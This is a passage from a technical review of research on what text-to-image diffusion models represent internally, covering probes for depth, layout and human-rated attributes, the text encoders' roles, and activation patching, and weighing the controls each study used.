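The last row is a control. A layer outputs so many numbers that a probe might find some combination that fits the labels by chance, or one that reflects only the network's architecture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The best scores from this copy, a Dice of 0.30 and a depth error of 0.95, were far worse than the trained network's. Training clearly put the information there, but the control can't show what the information is, since training may also have taught the network things that merely correlate with depth.

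The autoencoder row tests whether depth was already readable in the latent before the image network processed it. The gap is very large at step 5, but the comparison isn't quite fair because autoencoders of this kind learn from clean latents, and the latent is still full of noise. Step 15 is a better test because the latent is clean by then. At that step, the autoencoder's activations reveal the object fairly well (0.71) but still give poor depth estimates, with an error of 0.84 compared with 0.47 for the image network.

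Self-attention layers gave better results than convolutional ones. The convolutional layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8×8, where a 3×3 filter covers a large part of the picture. This makes sense if judging depth requires comparing parts of a scene that are far apart.

### Is the layout readable before it is visible?

Chen and colleagues claim that depth appears in the activations while the picture still looks like noise to a person. The probe outlined the salient object at step 2. They also decoded the partly denoised latents into pictures and ran the outside vision models on them. TRACER couldn't find the objects in the noisy pictures. In one example, a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout by step 5, while MiDaS failed until step 11.

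However, those pictures still contained the remaining noise, and TRACER and MiDaS are built for ordinary images. A fairer test would run them on the clean-image estimate, which removes the predicted noise in one step. *CAST* (2026) measured how well this estimate matched the prompt at each denoising step in three recent models. Rapid improvement ended about 11% of the way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, and by then the estimates already showed the main layout.

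Step 5 of 15 is a third of the way through denoising, and a preview of the hotel room would probably have shown its layout by then too, although noise schedules differ between models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. It is less certain that the layout would have been visible at step 2, which is 13% of the way through.

*DiffusionBrowser* (2025) reports something close to the fairer test on a video diffusion model. After 10% of the denoising steps, a predictor that read the model's internal features produced better depth maps than a leading depth model run on the clean estimate. Reading activations therefore seems to have some advantage very early in denoising, although the predictor had been trained for this exact task and the depth model hadn't. The same comparison matters for the natural-language readers discussed later.

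### Moving an object by changing the activations

To test whether the network uses the information that the probes read, Chen and colleagues used the probes to edit activations during generation:

1. They took a test image and its object mask, and shifted the mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by another 90 to 120 vertically. Each of the 371 images got five different shifts.
2. They started the run again with the same prompt, starting latent and random seed, and paused it at a self-attention layer in the decoder half of the U-Net.
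3. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted mask.
4. They passed the altered activations on to the next layer and let the run continue. They repeated this at every decoder self-attention layer for the first five steps, then left the model to finish the picture.
5. They ran TRACER on the finished picture and compared the object it found with the shifted mask.

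The adjustment in the third step uses the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activations,

$$g = \frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}\big(p_b(a_{l,t}),\, d'_b\big)}{\partial\, a_{l,t}},$$

where $p_b$ is the object probe, $d'_b$ is the shifted mask and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. This is ordinary neural-network training turned around, with the weights held still while the input changes. Because the probe is linear, the gradient at every position points along a single line, the difference between the "object" weights and the "background" weights. Only its sign and size vary from place to place. (The edits themselves didn't stay exactly on that line, because the Adam optimizer rescales each number separately.)

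Over 1,855 edited runs, the median Dice score between the shifted mask and the new object was 0.69. The baseline, which is the Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the unedited picture, was 0.46. It is well above zero because a large object overlaps its own shifted copy. For example, a square 300 pixels wide that moves 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically still overlaps its old position by 195×195 pixels, which gives a Dice score of 0.42.

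In the depth version of the experiment, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error relative to the shifted map was 0.63 for the new picture's depth and 1.02 for the original's. In a few hand-made examples, they copied an object's depth values to another part of the map, and a second object appeared there. When they moved the copy further back, the new object looked more distant.

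Edits late in the run couldn't effectively move the object, and extending the edits beyond the first five steps made almost no further difference.

The intervention shows that changing these activations changes the layout of the picture, which the random-weight control can't show. But the baselines of 0.46 and 1.02 show only what happens with no edit. A stronger control would make edits of the same size in random directions. I expect the main result would hold, since random edits seem unlikely to move objects to a chosen spot, but without this control we can't tell how specific the effect is to the probe's directions.

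*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) included this kind of control in a study of a vision transformer that classifies images. At the layer with the best depth probe, erasing the direction the probe reads raised the probe's average error from 0.88 to 1.60 metres, while erasing random directions gave an error of 0.87 metres. This shows that the depth signal is concentrated in one direction. It is weaker evidence that the network uses that direction, since removing what a probe reads is bound to hurt the probe.

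Another weakness of the 2023 study is that all its labels came from TRACER and MiDaS. The probes learned to reproduce those two models' outputs, including any consistent mistakes, and the researchers also used TRACER to evaluate the edited pictures. They had removed more than a third of the original images, so the scores apply to fairly clean pictures with an obvious subject.

### Depth or just position?

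In most photographs, things near the bottom of the frame are closer than things near the top. A probe could therefore predict depth fairly well from position alone.

In Sanghavi's experiment on indoor photographs, a probe on the trained classifier had an average error of 0.875 metres. On a classifier with random weights, the best error was about 1.07 metres, which is only about a fifth worse and still better than guessing the average depth everywhere. Sanghavi suggests that the random classifier does this well because the transformer receives an explicit code for the position of each patch, which is still present when the other weights are random.

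Stable Diffusion's U-Net has no such code, but it learns one. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, passed 500 photographs through three versions of Stable Diffusion and trained a linear probe to predict the row and column that each activation vector came from. In the lower blocks of the U-Net, where the grid is coarse, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. They also found two kinds of artefact:

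- Vectors from the corners of the grid were unusually similar to one another, even across unrelated pictures.
- In about 25% of the images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced small patches, mostly 2×2 positions, whose activations were abnormally large. Their locations differed between images and between denoising steps, and the patches didn't seem to reflect only what the picture showed there.

Loos and Linhardt warn that the large activations could interfere with depth estimation, though they didn't measure the effect. These activations appear in the decoder stage with a 16×16 grid, where position is also easy to read. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues got depth errors as low as 0.47 from the same stage.

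This exposes a gap in the random-weight control. If the U-Net learns its positional signal during training, a random copy may lack most of it, and a probe that relied on position would then do well on the trained network and badly on the random one. The simplest remedy would be to add a baseline that predicts from each pixel's coordinates alone, which Chen and colleagues didn't report.

Position may well have inflated the average scores, particularly for depth, but it can't explain everything. A predictor that used only coordinates would produce the same map for every picture, whereas the object probe traced people's limbs and the legs of chairs, so the probes must also have used information specific to each scene.

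Positional signals can also help a model arrange a scene. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In a version that represented words with random vectors, they found one cross-attention head (one of several attention operations running in parallel in a layer) that matched relation words to positions on the grid. For "above", its attention was strongest at the top of the image and faded smoothly downwards, which marked where the first object should go.

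This head was active from the first step, before there was any image. When Wang and colleagues removed its connection to the relation words, the share of pictures with the correct arrangement fell from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads had a negligible effect. A version of the model with a pretrained text encoder used a different mechanism, so the first may not appear in full-size models.

### Planes, shadows and materials

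Depth is only one property of a scene. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested several more, and used annotated photographs instead of labels from other models. (With suitable labels, the same approach extends to less physical properties, such as the human-rated attributes in the next section.)

Zhan and colleagues turned every property into a yes-or-no question about two regions of a photograph, such as whether region A is the shadow of region B, whether B holds A up, or whether they are two parts of one object with something else in front. To get activations, they added noise to the latent of the photograph and passed it through Stable Diffusion once, with an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over each region and gave the difference between the two averages to a linear classifier. For symmetric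 questions, such as whether two regions are the same material, they used the absolute difference so that swapping A and B couldn't change the answer. They chose the best layer and noise level on validation images and scored the classifier on separate test images.

They did the same for other vision models. DINOv2 learns from images without labels, OpenCLIP learns from images with captions, and VQGAN generates images token by token. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Guessing gives 50%.

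| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A further away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
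| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Zhan and colleagues concluded that Stable Diffusion's features are good for geometry, support, shadows and depth, and weaker for material and hidden objects. They acknowledge that the low scores could mean either that the network doesn't represent these properties well or that it represents them in a form a linear classifier can't read.

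The depth result is the least informative, despite being nearly perfect. The test included only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The photographs came from the same indoor dataset that Sanghavi used, where even a network with random weights gave partial information about depth. A classifier that only compared the two regions' heights in the frame might do quite well. Perpendicular planes are a better test because position presumably helps less and the models' scores are much further apart. Stable Diffusion did best on that test.

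VQGAN came last on every question. It is the only token-by-token generator in the comparison, but it is also older and was trained on a smaller dataset, so its result is weak evidence about that design in general.

The study included no intervention, so it shows only that the information is available. For all seven properties, the best layer in Stable Diffusion was the second of the four decoder stages, where Loos and Linhardt found the abnormally large activations.

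### Does this hold for diffusion transformers?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that diffusion transformers contain similar information. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) displayed the main directions of variation in the activations as colours. In the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, the main objects and their arrangement had settled by about 30% of the way through denoising, much as in the older Stable Diffusion 2.

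In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) read depth, salient objects and object categories from the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1-dev without changing its weights. Combining activations from four noise levels, instead of using a single, almost noise-free level, reduced the depth error on real photographs from 0.700 to 0.370. Salient objects were about as easy to read from one level as from four.

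The decoders in *MMDiff*, however, have about 36 million parameters in total, compared with at most a few thousand for each of the 2023 probes. They can do a lot of computation themselves, so this isn't a replication of the linear result. Akarken and colleagues wanted accurate depth maps and labels for generated pictures, and didn't test whether FLUX uses the information.

Results about individual layers are also hard to carry over to other models, because the best layer in one model may be a poor choice in another. In diffusion transformers, the usefulness of the activations tends to rise and then fall from the first layer to the last. According to *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026), the shape of that curve depends on how the model was trained, especially on whether it predicts the noise, the clean image or a velocity.

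The most careful test of linear probing in these models is *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026), which studied the direction from which a camera views a scene. Ding rendered pictures of a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor from different directions. For each view, the renderer adjusted the camera's aim and focal length to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels. This removes much of the problem with earlier depth probes, because the probe couldn't use the spheres' positions in the picture and had to rely on cues such as shading, shadows and apparent size.

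Even so, a probe might just pick up a few simple measurements, such as the length of a shadow. For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network that received only the measured sizes and shapes of the spheres and their shadows. The probe and the network both learned from one set of camera positions and were tested on new scenes, with cameras either close to those positions or well away from them. Guessing would give an average error of 90°.

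| Source of the prediction | Error near the training cameras | Error away from them |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (transformer) | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DiT-XL/2 (transformer) | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (transformer) | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| Measured sizes and shadows only | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Near the training cameras, the simple measurements did as well as any of the image models, so testing only there, as probing studies usually do, could not have distinguished a representation of viewpoint from a few visible cues. Farther from them, the measurements were almost useless, while most of the probes stayed accurate.

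This worked best for simple scenes. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, the error at viewpoints away from the training cameras rose to 94° for PixArt-α and 108° for Stable Diffusion 3, which is no better than guessing. The error was only 14° for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older U-Net, but that model also differs from the two transformers in size and training data.

Ding then intervened on PixArt-α, where viewing direction at one block was concentrated in a plane within the activations. Erasing that plane raised a probe's error at the next block from 7° to 37°, while erasing a random plane had almost no effect. Later blocks therefore get much of their viewpoint information through this plane.

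However, changing the plane during generation barely changed the viewpoint. Ding took rendered pictures that the model could reproduce faithfully and regenerated them with the plane set to a view 90° or 180° away. The materials, shadows and floor texture changed, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7°.

A second attempt was closer to the method of the 2023 study. At each step, Ding used the gradient of a probe's error to push the latent towards a view 90° away. This could bring the probe's prediction to within 10° of the target, but the viewpoint in the picture stayed the same and the spheres changed colour. The probe read only the activations at the spheres, which covered 5% of the latent but received 42% of the gradient, so changing their colour was the easiest way to change its prediction. The floor and background, which show most of the perspective, hardly changed.

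The edits that moved objects in Stable Diffusion v1.4 covered the whole grid, which may partly explain their success. Those experiments also measured success by the finished picture. If Ding had checked only the probe's prediction, the second attempt would have looked like a success too.

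## Does the meaning sit in the text encoder or in the image network?

Unlike depth and layout, which belong to a particular picture, some properties are associated with the word itself. Bears are dangerous and heavy however a model draws them, so a text-to-image model could get this information from its text encoder before the image network runs. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, argue that Stable Diffusion works this way. On their account, CLIP supplies the human-like meaning of an object, and the diffusion process is a visual decoder that turns this meaning into a picture.

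### Probes for human-rated attributes

Braunstein and colleagues used an existing set of ratings in which crowd workers scored 1,000 concrete nouns on 229 attributes, from 1 to 5. The attributes include "Is it dangerous?", "Does it have corners?" and "Do you love it?". The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 50 times per noun, with the noun alone as the prompt. They recorded the output of every CLIP layer and, at each of the 50 denoising steps, the U-Net's bottleneck and output.

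For every attribute and every recording point, they trained a linear probe by ridge regression. If $x_i$ holds the activations for noun $i$ and $y_i$ is its rating, the probe's weights $\beta$ and constant $c$ minimize

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta - c\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training nouns. Each probe was trained on 800 nouns and tested on how well it predicted ratings for the other 200.

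To test whether the probes' success was due to chance, Braunstein and colleagues shuffled the human ratings among the nouns 2,500 times and counted how often the shuffled ratings fitted the predictions better than the real ones did. On the final latent, 99.74% of the probes passed this test at the 5% level. A probe passes if it does reliably better than chance, even if only slightly, so the result shows that the latent contains some information about nearly every attribute.

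The claim about CLIP is based on the average error, which was lowest at CLIP's final layer and significantly higher at every point measured in the U-Net. Within the U-Net, the error at the bottleneck stayed almost constant throughout denoising. It was higher at the output, where it rose over the early steps before levelling off.

Non-spatial attributes ("Is it scary?") had lower errors than spatial ones ("Is it round?") at every stage, which Braunstein and colleagues found surprising for an image generator. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the error is measured in rating points, so an attribute that gets nearly the same rating for every noun will have a low error even if the probe has learned nothing. A fair comparison would divide each error by the spread of that attribute's ratings. The "spatial" group also includes questions such as "Would you find it in a zoo?", which have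 little to do with shape or size.

### Later layers cannot add information about the noun

The ratings in this study depend only on the noun, so every picture of a bear gets the same score for "dangerous", whether the bear is charging or asleep. This limits what any later stage can show.

Let $T$ be the noun, $e$ the CLIP output and $a_k$ the U-Net's activations at step $k$. The U-Net computes $a_k$ from $e$ and from random noise that has nothing to do with the noun. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then says that

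$$I(y; a_k) \le I(y; e) \le I(y; T),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. As long as CLIP gives each of the 1,000 nouns a different vector, $e$ identifies the noun completely and so contains everything there is to know about its ratings. The same would be true of a list that numbered the nouns from 1 to 1,000. It was therefore certain in advance that the image network would hold no more information about the ratings than CLIP does.

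The probes measure how easy the information is to read. A linear probe could not use a numbered list to predict ratings for new nouns, but it can predict them well from CLIP's vectors. The image network could have made the information easier to read. For instance, if its training pictures had taught it that a certain fruit is orange, this fact might be easy to read in the U-Net but hard to extract from CLIP's output. Braunstein and colleagues found that, on average, the information was no easier to read in the U-Net than in CLIP's output.

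But the comparison favours CLIP. Its vector for "bear" is the same in every run, whereas the U-Net's activations also reflect the pose, the background and everything else the noise changes. The U-Net's output is also close to a compressed picture, and it is hard to recognize a bear in a picture with a single weighted sum. Size attributes fit this explanation, since they were easier than average to read from CLIP's later layers and the U-Net's bottleneck but harder than average to read from the U-Net's output. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that no local part of the output expresses an object's size.

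Another test measured whether the model keeps attributes separate. Two attributes count as entangled for people if the similarity between their ratings across the nouns is in the top or bottom 5% of what shuffling produces. They count as entangled for the model if the similarity between their probes' weight vectors is in the top or bottom 5%.

| Where the probes read | Entangled only in the probes | Entangled only in human ratings | Probes and ratings agree |
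|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates attributes well and that the diffusion process blurs them together. However, the U-Net's output ranks first in the last column, which measures how closely each stage relates attributes the way people do.

The trend may also partly reflect the test. Before training the probes, the researchers compressed the activations to about 120 numbers for CLIP and 1,550 to 1,950 for the U-Net's output. Shuffled vectors with $n$ entries have a cosine similarity of roughly $0 \pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, so the 5% cutoff is about $1.645/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.15 for CLIP and 0.04 for the output. Two probes with a similarity of 0.1 would therefore count as entangled at the output but not in CLIP.

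To find out what the image network works out about a particular picture, researchers would need labels that vary between pictures made from the same prompt. Suppose they generate 50 lighthouses, and people rate how weathered each one looks. The rating of image $s$ for prompt $i$ is then

$$y_{i,s} = \mu_i + \delta_{i,s},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for the prompt and $\delta_{i,s}$ is how far the individual picture departs from it. The CLIP vector is identical in all 50 runs, so a probe on CLIP can predict $\mu_i$ at best. If a probe on the activations also predicts $\delta_{i,s}$, that information must have come from the starting noise and what the image network made of it. A second probe on the starting noise alone would help to separate the two.

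Braunstein and colleagues say that no dataset yet has labels that vary between images generated from the same prompt, and they plan to create one. Chen and colleagues took their depth labels from individual images, but each image had its own prompt, so the prompt could still explain part of the probes' success. Labels that vary within a prompt would also capture the model's implicit choices, which the next section covers.

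### What the image network gets from pictures

Another way to separate the two components is to give the image network a picture and no words. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues did this in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), using photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. Linhardt and colleagues added noise to the photographs and recorded activations much as Zhan and colleagues had, but averaged them over the whole picture. They paired the two photographs with the most similar activations and counted the third as the model's odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time, and even a perfect model could reach only about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

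| Model | Best U-Net layer, no prompt | Text encoder, object's name only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.5% | 48.5% |

In version 1.5, the U-Net matched human judgments of which objects are alike about as well from the photograph as the text encoder did from the name. The U-Net therefore represents some human-like similarities between objects without using CLIP's text encoder at run time. None of the scores is high, though. Linhardt and colleagues compare the U-Net's scores to those of models trained on a far smaller set of labelled photographs.

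The U-Net's representation was most human-like in the second block of its decoder half, where most attributes were also easiest to read. Braunstein and colleagues recorded only the bottleneck and the final output, so they may have missed this peak.

The text mattered most when the image was very noisy. Without a prompt, agreement with human choices fell as the noise increased, but it stayed fairly stable with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. Early in generation, when the latent is nearly all noise, the prompt is the network's only source of meaning.

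In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) compared Stable Diffusion with CLIP by making both match captions to pictures. For Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a picture, had the model predict the noise with each candidate caption, and chose the caption that gave the smallest error. Across ten benchmarks, the diffusion models often did better than CLIP on spatial relations but were weak at counting.

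Stable Diffusion's advantage over CLIP suggests that the image network does more than decode the text encoder's output, but some of the advantage could come from information that CLIP's text encoder produces and CLIP's matching score doesn't use. The score compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for every token.

A probing comparison in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reverses Braunstein and colleagues' ranking. Moon and colleagues tested where in Stable Diffusion 1.5 a concept such as Pikachu or Van Gogh's style is easiest to recognize. They trained one linear classifier on text embeddings and another on cross-attention activations recorded during denoising. They trained both on the same six short prompts for the concept, such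 as "a photo of Pikachu", with similar prompts for nine related concepts as negative examples. They then tested the classifiers on longer, more natural prompts that mentioned the concept.

The text classifier recognized the concept in 12.0% of these prompts and the activation classifier in 64.3%. The activation classifier used only six activation vectors to reach that figure, and using 600 raised it only to 65.8%, so the larger number of activations available doesn't explain the gap.

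However, Moon and colleagues report only the share of true cases that each classifier found, and a classifier that labels too many cases positive also scores well on that measure. The activations also depend on the text embeddings, so the same limit on added information applies. The difference seems to be in the format. A change of wording can apparently keep a simple classifier from detecting a concept in the text embeddings, while the image network's response to the concept is more uniform. One-word prompts have no wording to vary, which may be why CLIP did so well in the earlier study.

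### Pictures from halfway through the text encoder

The text encoder is itself a stack of layers, and Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a way to see what it has worked out at each one. They stop the encoder at layer $l$, apply its final normalization step to the vectors $h^l$, and give the result to the image network in place of the finished text embedding:

$$I = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^l)\big).$$

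The image network then generates a picture as usual. The method needs no training, and anyone can inspect the picture. Toker and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and to Deep Floyd, which uses T5, a language model trained only on text. They sampled every fourth layer and had people and GPT-4V label the pictures. Their main analysis covers prompts for which the finished embedding gave correct pictures.

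In Deep Floyd, simple prompts were depicted correctly at earlier layers than complex ones. A single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object in a given colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects in two colours only around layers 20 to 24. Images from earlier layers often contained the right elements in the wrong arrangement. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer showed the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts".

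Familiar animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. With T5, the pictures of rare animals became more specific in stages, showing first some animal, then some mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal.

The encoders also differed on captions with two nouns. With T5, the noun that governs the other grammatically ("table" in "kitchen table") tended to appear first, wherever it stood in the caption, while with CLIP it tended to be the noun mentioned first. This fits their training, since T5 learned from text and CLIP from matching captions to pictures, but the encoders differ in other ways, and each group had only 40 captions.

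The word "dik-dik" is in the prompt from the start, so the early layers must already contain the information that it is a dik-dik. Across the layers, the encoder gradually builds up a form of that information that the image network can use. The image network was trained only on the encoder's final embeddings, so a concept missing from the picture it makes from an earlier layer may still be present in that layer in a form the network hasn't learned to use. The gradual build-up is therefore evidence about how the encoder and image network work together, and weaker evidence about what information the encoder holds at each layer.

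The method is also useful for diagnosing failures. When a simple prompt with one coloured object or a spatial relation failed, an earlier layer had given a correct picture in about 80% of cases, though some of these may be luck, since each extra layer is another attempt. For rare animals and celebrities this seldom happened, which suggests that the encoder lacked the knowledge. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

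### Does the image network use the structure of the sentence?

*Diffusion Lens* shows that text encoders combine words into scenes, but not that the image network needs them to. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* by removing the context from the text embeddings. To replace the vector for "red" in "a red cube", they collected unrelated sentences with "red" in the same position, ran them through the encoder and averaged the vectors for "red". The average keeps the word's meaning and position but contains nothing about a cube. They did this for every word and gave the results to unmodified image models.

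On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions, the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Embedding | Two objects | Position | Colours on the right objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | full | 82.6 | 27.8 | 52.0 | 66.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | no context | 77.5 | 23.8 | 49.8 | 63.9 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | full | 90.4 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 70.4 |
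| FLUX.1 schnell | no context | 88.8 | 36.3 | 55.1 | 70.7 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | full | 92.7 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 82.3 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | no context | 58.9 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 71.3 |

In the first two models, the image network can evidently work out which colour goes with which object from word meanings and word order alone. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that this is common in diffusion transformers, but their figures for FLUX.2 support that less well. FLUX.2 is the newest of the three models and the only one that uses a large language model (Qwen3) as its encoder. Without context, it lost a third of its score on prompts with two objects and a quarter on matching colours to objects.

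For two older U-Net models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a vision-language model judged the context-free pictures at least as faithful to the prompt as the normal ones in only 0.2% and 4% of cases. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence. But the pictures were completely unrelated to the prompts, which is a more drastic failure than mixing up colours. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), a study of copied training images, explains that CLIP's training concentrates a caption's meaning in the vector for the end-of-text token. Averaging that vector over unrelated sentences would erase most of its information about the prompt.

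Spingarn and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training a U-Net and a diffusion transformer of equal size on pictures of coloured shapes, both with T5 as the encoder. Without context, the transformer's pictures were at least as faithful as its normal ones in 68% of cases, compared with 26% for the U-Net. So the architecture does seem to matter. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, joint attention may add to the difference, because it lets the image network do some of the encoder's work.

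None of this directly refutes Braunstein and colleagues. Their one-word prompts had no context to remove, and the averaged vector for "bear" still contains whatever the encoder has learned about bears. The encoder could supply the meanings of the words while the image network determines how they fit together.

The image network can learn the meanings itself. Wang and colleagues trained several small diffusion transformers, and the version with random word vectors placed the shapes correctly in 84% of pictures, compared with 81% for a version with T5. Everything the random-vector version had learned about "square" or "above" was therefore in the image network. It still needed word order, because the figure fell to 21% without position information.

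The version with T5 relied on the encoder instead. T5 mixes the whole sentence into each word's vector, and the image network took the spatial relation mainly from the vector for the second shape. Hiding the relation word made little difference. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the "lower left" component from the second shape's vector and added one for "upper right", the shapes moved to match and kept their colours.

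This made the model fragile. Inserting "the" before the second shape reduced correct placements from 81% to 50%, while the random-vector version was unaffected. So which component interprets the sentence depends on what the image network had to learn during training, and either arrangement can produce similar pictures.

### Language models as text encoders

Developers increasingly use large language models in place of CLIP and T5, or alongside them, as *GRAN-TED* (2025) notes. The best controlled evidence on what this changes comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image models with the same U-Net design, data and training recipe, varying only the encoder or how they took vectors from it. GPT-4o then scored how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts, from 0 to 1.

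| Text encoder | Layer used | All prompts | Prompts with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | last | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| T5 | last | 0.741 | 0.599 |
| Mistral-7B | first | 0.375 | 0.278 |
| Mistral-7B | 15th | 0.725 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | last | 0.675 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B | average of all | 0.769 | 0.630 |
| bge-Gemma2 | average of all | 0.789 | 0.712 |

Mistral-7B is an ordinary language model, while bge-Gemma2 is tuned to produce text embeddings. Using Mistral's last layer, the usual choice, gave worse results than the older T5. A language model uses its last layer to predict the next word, and a middle layer worked better. Normalizing the vectors from every layer and averaging them worked best, which suggests that different layers contain different useful information about the prompt.

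Mistral's first layer gives each token's own vector, without context or word order. This U-Net was trained on such vectors from the beginning and still did far worse with them than with any other input. Unfamiliar vectors therefore aren't the only reason U-Nets fail without context, though the missing word order must account for part of the failure.

A better encoder also changes where developers can most easily improve a model. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) tries to match colours and other attributes to the right objects by adding placement instructions to the prompt and by guiding the attention layers of the image network. The added instructions improved colour matching about three times as much on Sana, whose encoder is the language model Gemma, as on Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP. On Stable Diffusion, guiding attention tended to contribute more. According to the paper, Gemma can represent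 such instructions and CLIP largely can't, so with CLIP the correction has to happen inside the image network.

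## Where and when does the model decide what the prompt leaves open?

The prompt "a photo of a person" leaves gender, age and hair colour open, but each generated picture shows a specific person, such as a woman with grey hair or a man with a beard. The image network determines these details at some point between the starting noise and the finished picture.

Researchers have looked for the layers that determine details the prompt leaves open, and for the point in denoising after which it is too late to change them. Many of their tools come from related work on where a model stores its knowledge of things the prompt does name.

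### Copying activations from one run to another

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted activation patching (also called causal tracing) from research on language models. To find the layers that matter for an artist's style, they ran Stable Diffusion three times on a prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh":

1. In the clean run, the model generated the picture normally.
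2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the picture lost the style.
3. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, that one layer's activations carry enough information to produce it. In models that answer questions, researchers can measure the effect of patching directly. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), for example, tracks the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers. A picture has no such score, so Basu and colleagues used CLIP to rate how well it matched the caption $c$. The effect of layer $l$ is then

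$$\left|\,\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}^{(l)}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|.$$

In the U-Net, the layers that mattered were scattered and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers could restore nothing, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through them. In the CLIP text encoder, the only important layer was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name. Editing that layer's weights removed styles and objects, but the same edit to later self-attention layers did not.

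Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on SDXL and DeepFloyd in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and did not get the same simple result. Neither text encoder had a single important layer, and in DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect either.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

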